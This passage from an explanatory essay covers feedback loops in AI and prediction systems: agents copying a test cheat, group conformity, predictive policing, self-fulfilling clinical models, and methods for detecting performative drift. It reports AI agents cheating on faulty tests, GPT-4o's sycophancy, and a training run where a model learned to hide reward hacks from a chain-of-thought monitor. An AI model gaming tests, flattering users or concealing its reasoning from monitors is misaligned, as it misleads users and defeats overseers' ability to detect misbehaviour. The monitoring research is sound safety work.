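Warnings also reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. But the timing of a warning mattered a great deal. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in teams where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% where the record did not label it. In a study of how ideas spread between agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave it near-total immunity. Harmful ideas also spread less well than harmless ones in their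 tests, and more capable models tended to resist them better. In *Thought Virus*, a bias planted in one agent reached all of a six-agent network but weakened as it spread.

Handing work to a new agent also limits the damage. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of a comparison group that began with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of the comparison group.

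It would be risky to conclude that some models are simply safe, because Hu and colleagues found roughly the opposite ranking of companies from Vaid. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat between 52% and 85% of the time, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time. Differences in model versions and tasks may explain the reversal. GPT-5.5's low rate applied only to first attempts. When its code failed and it could try again with the error messages, it cheated in 14.5% of cases after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten, which a check on first submissions alone would have missed.

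### Preferences that no single agent has

A group of agents can also acquire a preference that none of its members has alone, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Software repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five meetings and did not know that a wider population existed. For three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the 15th round.

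Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had no favourite. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so an audit of agents with empty memories would have found no bias. By its third meeting, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each extra M then entered another agent's memory and made M more likely again.

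Once a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert everyone else, depending on the model and the letter.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four other model versions and eleven pairs of words. The team was largely the same, so this is not an independent replication. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly identical tendencies. Group size also affected the result. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more ended up preferring "gay", so a test with five agents would have wrongly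 predicted the preference of a group of ten. For most pairs, the result became completely predictable above a certain group size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. The largest groups were simulated using the models' recorded response probabilities.

According to an article about the study from City St George's, Flint's university, the bias is a mismatch between individuals and their group in a simple game, not a departure from human values. A group's preference for one letter harms nobody, but the same mechanism could affect a choice that matters.

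De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to that with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social. Software picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked for its own. If m is the group's lean, from −1 (everyone holds one opinion) to +1 (everyone holds the other), the probability that an agent picked the +1 opinion was close to

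P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

for almost every model and pair. Here h is the model's own bias and β is its tendency to follow the majority. Near an even split, with no bias, a full round of updates multiplies the lean by about β, so β acts as the loop gain. Above 1, the group can lock into the opinion that its members would otherwise reject, provided that their own bias is weak enough. At a β of 2, for example, this can happen for any h up to about 0.27. More than 60% of the pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for the ChatGPT model tested, GPT-5 mini.

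A group of agents can stay locked into an opinion even after the agents that caused the shift are gone. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On one question about gender, the group switched sides and stayed there, but on renewable energy, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change. The agents in these tests saw only a list of opinions and answered without much reasoning, which probably made them conform more than agents with real work to do. Still, an alarm that reacts to change would sound while the group was switching and stop once it had settled on the wrong side.

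### What a monitor would have to track

A monitor for a group of agents would first have to record exposure, meaning which agents read whose work and when. Vaid could compare agents with and without a cheating neighbour only because the experiment fixed who saw what. Memory histories like Latitude's record something similar for shared notes, but code repositories and chat channels would need their own records of what each agent read. An operator can use exposure data to estimate the number of readers k and the copying rate q, and from these the gain. The operator has to measure q separately for different models, tasks and labels, and for first attempts and retries.

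The operator also needs to know how often unexposed agents start the behaviour, because the total share of cheaters is ambiguous without that rate. If 11% of the agents in Vaid's networks had started cheating independently in each round, a gain of only 0.75 would have produced the same rise to 30%. Removing the shared code would then have achieved less than fixing the faulty test.

Estimates of the copying rate are imprecise when exposures are few. If 14 of 84 exposed agents copy a behaviour, the measured rate is 17%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If six agents see each instance, the true gain could be from about 0.5 to 1.5 new copies per instance, so the operator cannot tell whether the behaviour is growing or dying out. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes around 1,350 exposures. Exposed agents may also differ from the rest in other ways, for instance because neighbours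 often work on the same faulty task, and only a randomised test can rule that out.

Some group failures involve no copying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which 117 succeeded. Agents in a pricing game matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, with no private channel between them. To catch such cases, a monitor would have to track how many agents make the same choice at once, how closely their actions correlate, and the total load on every shared resource.

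Correlation between agents can be expressed as an effective team size, which is the number of independent agents a group is equivalent to. In the least favourable case that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes, N agents are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)) independent ones, where c reflects how much the agents overlap. If c is 0.1, a hundred agents count as about nine, and a group of any size counts as no more than ten. The same arithmetic could apply to a panel of evaluator models built on one underlying model.

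For opinions and conventions, the quantities to track are how far the group currently leans towards one option and how close it is to a tipping point. Before deployment, an operator can estimate an agent's conformity (β) and bias (h) by showing it made-up examples of how a group is divided and recording its answers. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) proposes a related way to separate conformity from bias for agents arranged on a grid.

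These measurements go out of date when the group changes. Moving the same agents to a larger team, or letting more of them read one file, raises k and therefore the gain, even if every agent behaves exactly as it did when tested. Interactions between agents can have the same effect without anyone planning it. Hu and colleagues found that several AI coordinators gave more tasks to a coder that cheated than to an honest version of the same model, because the cheating coder's record of passed tests looked better. If the team shares its code, the other agents then see more of the cheating coder's work.

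## When a loop distorts the measurements meant to reveal it

The AI coordinators that gave more work to a cheating coder had accurate records showing that the coder had passed more tests, but the cheating had made passed tests weaker evidence of good work. Feedback loops can make the indicators on an operator's dashboard unreliable in the same way. Checking those indicators more often does not help, because they hold steady or even improve while the harm grows.

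### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then produce the next records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as drawing coloured balls from an urn.

One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either.

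With three red balls and one black, the officer goes to A with probability 75%. The next recorded crime will therefore also be in A with probability 75%. In general, with n_A red balls, n_B black balls and a crime rate of λ in both districts, the probability that the next record comes from A is

λn_A ÷ (λn_A + λn_B) = n_A ÷ (n_A + n_B)

The crime rate cancels out, so new records match the urn's existing mix on average. If 75% of the balls are red, the forecast is that 75% of recorded crime will be in A, and on average it is correct. A forecast from an urn that is 20% red would be just as accurate. The loop gain for the share of red balls is exactly 1, so an early imbalance caused by chance neither grows nor shrinks.

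The share of patrols eventually settles at a random level whose distribution depends only on the starting balls, so further patrolling never reveals that the districts are the same. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every split equally likely, so there is an 80% chance that one district ends up with more than 60% of the patrols. Starting with three red and one black gives district A the majority 87.5% of the time.

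If crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, but too slowly to matter to a real police department. By a rough calculation, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need more than 300 billion recorded crimes before B's share reached 90%. The runaway is much faster when the rates are further apart and old records fade. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, whose estimated rates of drug use differed by 31%, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the district with the higher rate, although a 56.7% share would have matched the estimates.

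Residents' own reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. If those reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives the busier district a share of about 60% instead of 56.7%, a small error. But this assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't.

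Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records from each area in proportion to the time officers spend there. An officer who spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, at equal crime rates, finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 0.9 from each. When they filtered the input of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this way, its simulated forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. A department that logs its patrols could also correct for uneven attention by dividing the crimes found in each area by the number of visits. Neither method works if officers find more crime per visit in A because they search harder there.

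### A model that scores better as more patients die

A worse case occurs in medicine, where the harm itself can improve the standard score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, first version 2023, published in *Patterns* in 2025) proves that a prediction model can lead doctors to make harmful decisions and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before, or better.

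One example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to identify these patients. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating exactly the patients who benefit.

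A hypothetical hospital with 200 patients a year illustrates the effect on the score. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months, and the model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital then limits radiotherapy to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. The slow group still gets it, though it does not help them, and 60 still survive. Without treatment, survival in the fast group falls to 20.

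The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Before the change, 60% of survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones:

AUC = 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60

Afterwards there are 80 survivors, 75% of them with slow tumours, and 120 deaths, two thirds of them with fast tumours:

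AUC = ¾ × ⅔ + ½ × (¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔) ≈ 0.71

The score rises by 0.11 even though twenty more patients a year die within six months. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found score increases of more than 0.1 in harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects.

Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted percentages match actual ones, would have exposed the problem at this hospital, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But the same check would also raise an alarm for a good model. In the reverse example, a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating the patients with the poorest predicted survival. The fast group's survival rises from 20% to 40%, so the predictions for that group are again wrong by 20 points. The AUC also drops from 0.71 to 0.60, so an operator who trusted it would withdraw this model and keep the harmful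 one.

They proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not affected outcomes, because either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is good. The common response to such drift is to retrain the model. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for the fast group, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. Because its predictions would match outcomes again, the alarm would stop while patients in that group continued to die untreated.

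Intensive care could have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may fall further. ECMO might later improve enough to be worthwhile for them, but no new data would show this.

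The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. In that setting, anyone who knows the hospital's earlier policy can still interpret the AUC. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only those with the best outlook, a rising AUC always means harm. The paper offers no such rule for real hospitals, which have mixed policies and many features.

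### When users reward the fault

Users' approval can also be part of a feedback loop. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

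OpenAI released the update to users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual tests the company ran before the release. The offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. The A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, also looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results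 and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test measured largely what the training had rewarded, so it was less independent than it looked, even though its users had played no part in building the model. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those ratings produces a more flattering model, which then scores higher on a test that counts thumbs-ups. A larger test would have had the same bias and would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

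It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift and that the model's memory of past conversations had made it worse in some cases. The episode covers just one update, so it shows how such a loop can start but not how fast it would have grown over repeated rounds of training.

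From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to "Nerdy", an optional personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style scored answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

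The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. As mentions of goblins increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more frequent in the model's answers, some of those answers went into later training data, and training on them made the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data, but does not estimate how much of the rise came from this recycling rather than from the reward itself.

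The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. The first investigation had begun because users found the model overfamiliar, and it covered goblins because a safety researcher had seen a few mentions of them and asked to include them. No failing evaluation or jump in a training metric had revealed the problem.

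The reward had been favouring a habit that nobody wanted, so a higher reward score would have looked like successful training. Mentions of goblins are at least harmless and easy to count. A tendency to agree with the user could build up in the same way, and it would be harder to detect because no single word identifies it.

### When the monitor's signal enters training

Engineers can also create a loop through the monitor. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluator models can read it for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI found that this often works with reasoning models such as o3-mini because they state their intentions openly. It also warned that a model penalised for what it writes there can learn to hide its intentions and continue misbehaving.

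Google has since measured this in a small training run that fed into none of its products. The run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

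Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted openly discussed hacks would have recorded a 10% drop in hacking, and one that counted suspicious words a 61% drop, even though hacking had increased.

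This was one small run, and the effect does not always appear. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's 2026 report on similar accidents with some of its released models, found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure and still expects enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning less useful. The strength of the penalty and the length of training may explain the different results, but neither company has published a threshold below which such training is safe.

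Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use them to find and fix weaknesses in its training environments, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Fixing environments this way is much safer than penalising the reasoning, but it can still change what the monitor's readings mean. Suppose an environment has 100 exploitable flaws and the monitor detects 80 of them. Once engineers have fixed those 80, the environment is far better, but the monitor reads zero because it cannot detect the 20 flaws that remain.

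### Would better metrics solve the problem?

Each of these faults was visible in some measurement, which is a good argument for choosing better metrics. A measure is independent of a loop if the system cannot improve the reading without improving what the operator cares about. The table lists three common kinds of measure and how well each would probably have performed.

| Fault | Held-out group | Outside outcome | Delayed survey |
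|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow their own records | Shows it, if officers visit districts chosen at random on some days | Insurance claims might show it for theft, but not for drug use | Shows it, if residents answer honestly |
| Radiotherapy goes to the wrong patients | Shows it, if some clinicians work without the model | Survival rates show a decline but not its cause | Misses it, since the patients who died cannot answer |
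| A chat model flatters its users | Misses it, if the comparison uses the same ratings as the training | A test with known correct answers shows it | Might show regret, but flattered users may stay satisfied |
| Goblins multiply | An older model shows it, if someone compares word counts | Word counts in human writing show it | Probably misses it, since one goblin bothers nobody |
| A model hides its shortcuts | A run without the penalty shows the difference | Inspecting the solutions shows it | Misses it unless the shortcuts cause failures that users notice |

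A common mistake is to hold out data instead of people. If the hospital sets aside a fifth of its new patient records and tests the model on them, the AUC will still be about 0.71, because the same treatment policy produced those records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' survival with that of other clinicians' patients. OpenAI's A/B test, by contrast, had a proper comparison group, but the ratings it compared were part of the loop.

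Trials also need many patients. In the radiotherapy example, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop that size needs about 385 patients in each group, which would take nearly four years at 200 patients a year. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, which raises the number further. About 80 in each group would be enough if the trial included only patients with fast-growing tumours, but a hospital that suspected these patients benefited most from radiotherapy would be unlikely to have stopped treating them. Comparing survival before and after the model's arrival is easier, but other treatments may have changed in the meantime.

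*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding a model's output from randomly chosen patients. This allows accurate monitoring, but it can do harm if the model is good, and it becomes harder to justify as clinicians come to rely on the tool. The paper also gives the example of a model that prompts doctors to prescribe drugs that prevent HIV infection. The drugs prevent some of the infections the model predicted, so the model looks less accurate the better it works.

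Where a trial is impossible, an operator can give less weight to outcomes that the system influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for models that judge whether further treatment is worthwhile. Like the filter that Ensign and colleagues applied to police records, this approach leaves less data to learn from. It also requires some patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction, and there are none in the radiotherapy example.

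In policing, even a rough outside estimate can reveal a large distortion. In the Oakland data, the district with the most records had 609 drug incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on public health surveys put drug use in the first district at only about 1.6 times that in the second. People may lie about drug use in surveys, but they would have to lie a lot to account for the difference. Random patrols would also expose a large distortion fairly quickly. If the records put 75% of crime in district A and the true share is half, about 300 random visits at a crime rate of 10% would probably show the discrepancy. But telling a rate of 10% from one of 11% would take about 15,000 visits to each district.

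OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without a long study, by giving the model false claims and bad plans and counting how often it agreed. It had research under way on related behaviour but had not made any of it a condition of release, and it added sycophancy tests after the rollback. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people come to regret, but many people may keep enjoying a model that agrees with them. The testers' sense that something was off was probably the most independent measure available in April 2025, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the A/B test.

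Someone also has to know what to measure. Counting the word "goblin" was easy once people had noticed it. An automated search for any word on the rise would have found it too, but a check of 50,000 words with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would also flag about 50 words by mistake with every new model. Comparing each model only with the one before may miss a habit that grows a little with every generation, so at least one comparison should use text that the models did not write.

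Google's measure of hidden shortcuts worked because it examined the solutions, which the penalty on the reasoning did not directly affect. If Google also penalised the features this measure looks for, the model might learn shortcuts that lack them. Operators can weaken an independent measure without training on it. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score is also optimising for that score, though less intensely than training would. If luck and real quality account for equal parts of the variation in scores, about half of that version's lead over the average will disappear when the company tests it again.

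## Telling a feedback loop from ordinary change

Even a measure that no loop can distort shows only that something has changed, not why. A music service recommends more Christmas songs in December. Its recommendations can also drift because listeners mostly play what it suggests, and it then suggests more of the same. Either change might grow for a few weeks and then level off. The two could be told apart in January, when the demand for Christmas songs ends, but most changes don't end on a known date.

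A wave of new users or a software update can produce the same curve as a feedback loop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a change without a loop. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on subtly harmful medical advice made two small open models less aligned on self-interest, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not.

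*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a drift monitor for an application with hundreds of millions of users, which works from structured summaries of the data. An alert could mean that new users are asking different questions, or that existing users have given up asking questions the application answers badly, which would be a feedback loop.

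Ordinary persistence and a feedback loop can produce the same records, even when monitoring follows the same cases from one day to the next. Suppose a search engine rates how newsy each page is, and a page rated one point above another today is on average 0.97 points above it tomorrow. The whole 0.97 could come from newsy pages staying newsy, or natural persistence could account for 0.92 and clicks brought in by the rating itself for the other 0.05. The two days' records would look the same in both cases, however many pages they covered.

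### Adding noise on purpose

Wager and colleagues, whose hypothetical search engine this is, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. It works like a small randomised trial:

1. Compute today's prediction for each page, draw a small random number for each, and publish the sum.
2. Wait one period, then compute the new predictions.
3. Fit a straight line to the new predictions plotted against the old random numbers. Its slope estimates β, the strength of the feedback.

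The random numbers in the published predictions are unrelated to the season, the news or the merits of the page, so tomorrow's predictions can depend on them only if the published predictions changed the data that tomorrow's predictions use. Checking for this dependence doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how the predictions might affect the data.

In symbols, the estimate and its variance are

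β̂ = Cov(new predictions, added noise) ÷ Var(added noise)

Var(β̂) ≈ σ² ÷ (n × σ_ν²)

where n is the number of cases, σ_ν is the standard deviation of the added noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the new predictions, which act as natural noise here. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the margin of error, and so does doubling the added noise.

Much of the natural noise can be estimated from today's predictions, so Wager and colleagues subtract the expected value first. In the example above, if the ratings are equally spread out on both days, today's rating accounts for about 94% of the variation in tomorrow's (0.97²). Subtracting that part cuts the number of cases needed by a factor of about 17.

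For an 80% chance of detecting a loop at the usual 5% significance level, the method needs about

n = 7.84 × σ² ÷ (σ_ν² × β²)

A slope of 0.05 requires 78,400 cases when the remaining natural noise is 0.5 and the added noise is 0.1. A slope of 0.01 requires 25 times as many.

| Feedback slope β | Cases needed, added noise 0.1 | Cases needed, added noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 784 | 125 |
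| 0.05 | 78,400 | 12,544 |
| 0.01 | 1,960,000 | 313,600 |

Strong loops are easy to find. A slope of 0.05 is harmless by itself, but the precision needed to detect it is also useful near a gain of 1. Telling a gain of 1.05 from a gain of exactly 1 takes 78,400 cases, the same number as telling a slope of 0.05 from zero, because the number depends only on the size of the gap.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier running in a search engine. Engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this might create bad loops. The pilot used about 100,000 log records, half to fit the model and half to simulate feedback from half a dozen made-up rules. One rule, for example, raised a feature's next value whenever that feature was already high and the prediction was positive. Over five simulated periods with added noise of 0.1, the method recovered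 the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. This was a reasonable test, and a fairly hard one because the rules broke some of the method's assumptions, but it did not find a loop in the live system.

The noise is small enough to tolerate. Predictions in the pilot were in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where adding 0.1 raises a 50% prediction to 52.5%. But small noise tests only small changes. If the search engine promotes a page only when its rating crosses a threshold, noise reveals the effect only for pages already near that threshold. Wager and colleagues allowed for such a jump, but they had good reason to think they knew where it would be.

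### Loops that run through retraining

The method also assumes that the model stays fixed. A feedback loop that runs through retraining is much harder to find this way, because the noise on any one case barely affects a model trained on all of them. Across 78,400 cases, independent noise of 0.1 averages out to less than 0.001.

An operator could instead shift a whole group of predictions in the same direction and see how the next version of the model responds. But each retraining would provide only one observation. If the company retrains monthly and makes deliberate shifts as large as the natural variation between versions, even a slope of 0.5 would take about 31 retrainings to detect, or more than two and a half years. Training several separate copies of the model would shorten the wait, at several times the cost.

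Errors also carry over from one round to the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split the error in a retrained model into two parts. One comes from the limited data in the current round. The other comes from earlier errors, which changed the model that people were using and therefore the data it collected. In the simplest case, with a single parameter and a gain of g per retraining, the variance settles at

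s² ÷ (1 − g²)

where s² is the variance from one round's data alone. At a gain of 0.9, the true margin of error is about 2.3 times what the ordinary formula gives. An interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time would contain it only about 61% of the time.

Gao and colleagues found substantial errors of this kind in experiments, even after repeated retraining. One test system was a language model router, whose choices determined which responses it later learned from. Their correction makes small deliberate changes to the deployed policy and estimates how much the data changes in response, so it too requires disturbing the system. It also gives a margin of error only for the point where a model eventually settles, so it can't give one for a runaway loop, where the model never settles.

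### Replacing the prediction altogether

A bolder approach is to ignore the model for some cases. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2025, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call drift performative if a model's own predictions cause it and intrinsic otherwise.

One detector assigns labels in a checkerboard pattern. For example, a lender could divide applicants into two income bands. For 1,000 applications, the software approves everyone in the lower band and refuses everyone in the upper one, whatever the model predicts. It then swaps the bands after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, each band should grow while it is getting approvals. A statistical test compares how the bands change under approval and under refusal. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse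 each time the software swaps the bands.

In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the detector usually found strong performative drift and worked despite most intrinsic drift. It was less reliable when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. When there was no performative drift, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but their statistical test had a threshold of 1%.

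ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, monitors the incoming data. Paired with a simple classifier, it detected all but the weakest performative drift and did better than the checkerboard. But it is designed to react to intrinsic drift as well, so an alarm does not identify the cause. Another ordinary detector, DDM, monitors the model's error rate. It never detected the loop, because the loop did not make the classifier less accurate.

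Detection also depends on when the test is run. Once the classifier had pushed the incoming data to a stable state, the data stopped changing, which left little to detect. Letting the classifier handle just a quarter of the cases noticeably reduced the checkerboard's detection rate. An operator who tests for a loop after it has levelled off may wrongly conclude that there never was one.

No suitable real-world data existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. The detector worked almost perfectly on water quality and loan data, except at the weakest level of feedback. It failed at every level on credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. This is a serious weakness, because many of the areas where people worry most about loops involve rare events.

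Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, went on to test for part of the loop before a model is even in use. They assign predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ. Comparing an expert's own predictions would not do, because the expert gives different predictions to different kinds of people. If p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, their estimate of the number of cases needed for each prediction is

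N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] ÷ [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Suppose 10% of borrowers default if a lender treats them as safe, and 12% if it treats them as risky and charges more. The formula gives about 1,880 borrowers in each group. At that size, the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would find the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires about 3,840 borrowers per group.

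They also tried the test on data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found a tiny effect in the men's section and none in the women's. On random samples of 100,000 cases, the test detected the men's effect only 52% of the time. They call such settings "regions of indistinguishability", where the effect is too small to detect with the cases available.

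A positive result would show that predictions change outcomes. That alone would not prove that a loop exists, because the outcomes must also affect later predictions, for instance through retraining.

### Monitoring accuracy inside a known loop

Sometimes the operator already knows about the loop and wants to know whether the model is getting worse. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. If the appointment keeps the patient out of hospital, a good prediction looks like a mistake, as with the drugs that prevent HIV infection.

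They compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

- The model's average accuracy falls below a set level. They measure accuracy separately for patients it flags as high-risk and for those it does not.
- The same accuracy falls below a set level within any of several chosen groups of patients.
- The model is overconfident, with predicted risks more extreme than the true ones for some group of patients.

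Each of the three criteria can use either ordinary records, in which clinicians chose the treatment, or data from patients whose treatment was decided partly by chance, which makes six procedures.

The procedures for the two accuracy criteria correct for clinicians' choices by giving more weight to patients who got an unusual treatment. If only 20% of high-risk patients go without a follow-up, each of them counts five times. The correction fails if every high-risk patient gets a follow-up, which is more likely when the model is accurate and clinicians trust it.

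Feng and colleagues simulated twelve versions of a sudden change after the 500th patient, varying its size, the patients it affected and the treatment for which the predictions went wrong. A naive monitor that did not account for clinicians' choices was the fastest to detect the change when it affected the whole population, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped as soon as clinicians began acting on its predictions. The same monitor was among the slowest in some other versions.

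The overconfidence criterion was consistently the most powerful of the three. Randomised data sped up detection when the predictions went wrong for patients with a follow-up, who were less common in the ordinary records, but slowed it down when the predictions went wrong for patients without one. With the overconfidence criterion, ordinary records worked about as well as randomised data.

That helps hospitals that cannot randomise, but it relies on the untestable assumption that the records contain everything that influences both the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome. If clinicians book follow-ups for patients who look frail, and frailty is not in the records, the monitor can wrongly signal a fault in the model or miss a real one. The overconfidence criterion can also raise an alarm about a model that was badly calibrated from the start. All six procedures test for a decline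 in accuracy, so none would flag a loop that leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Language models

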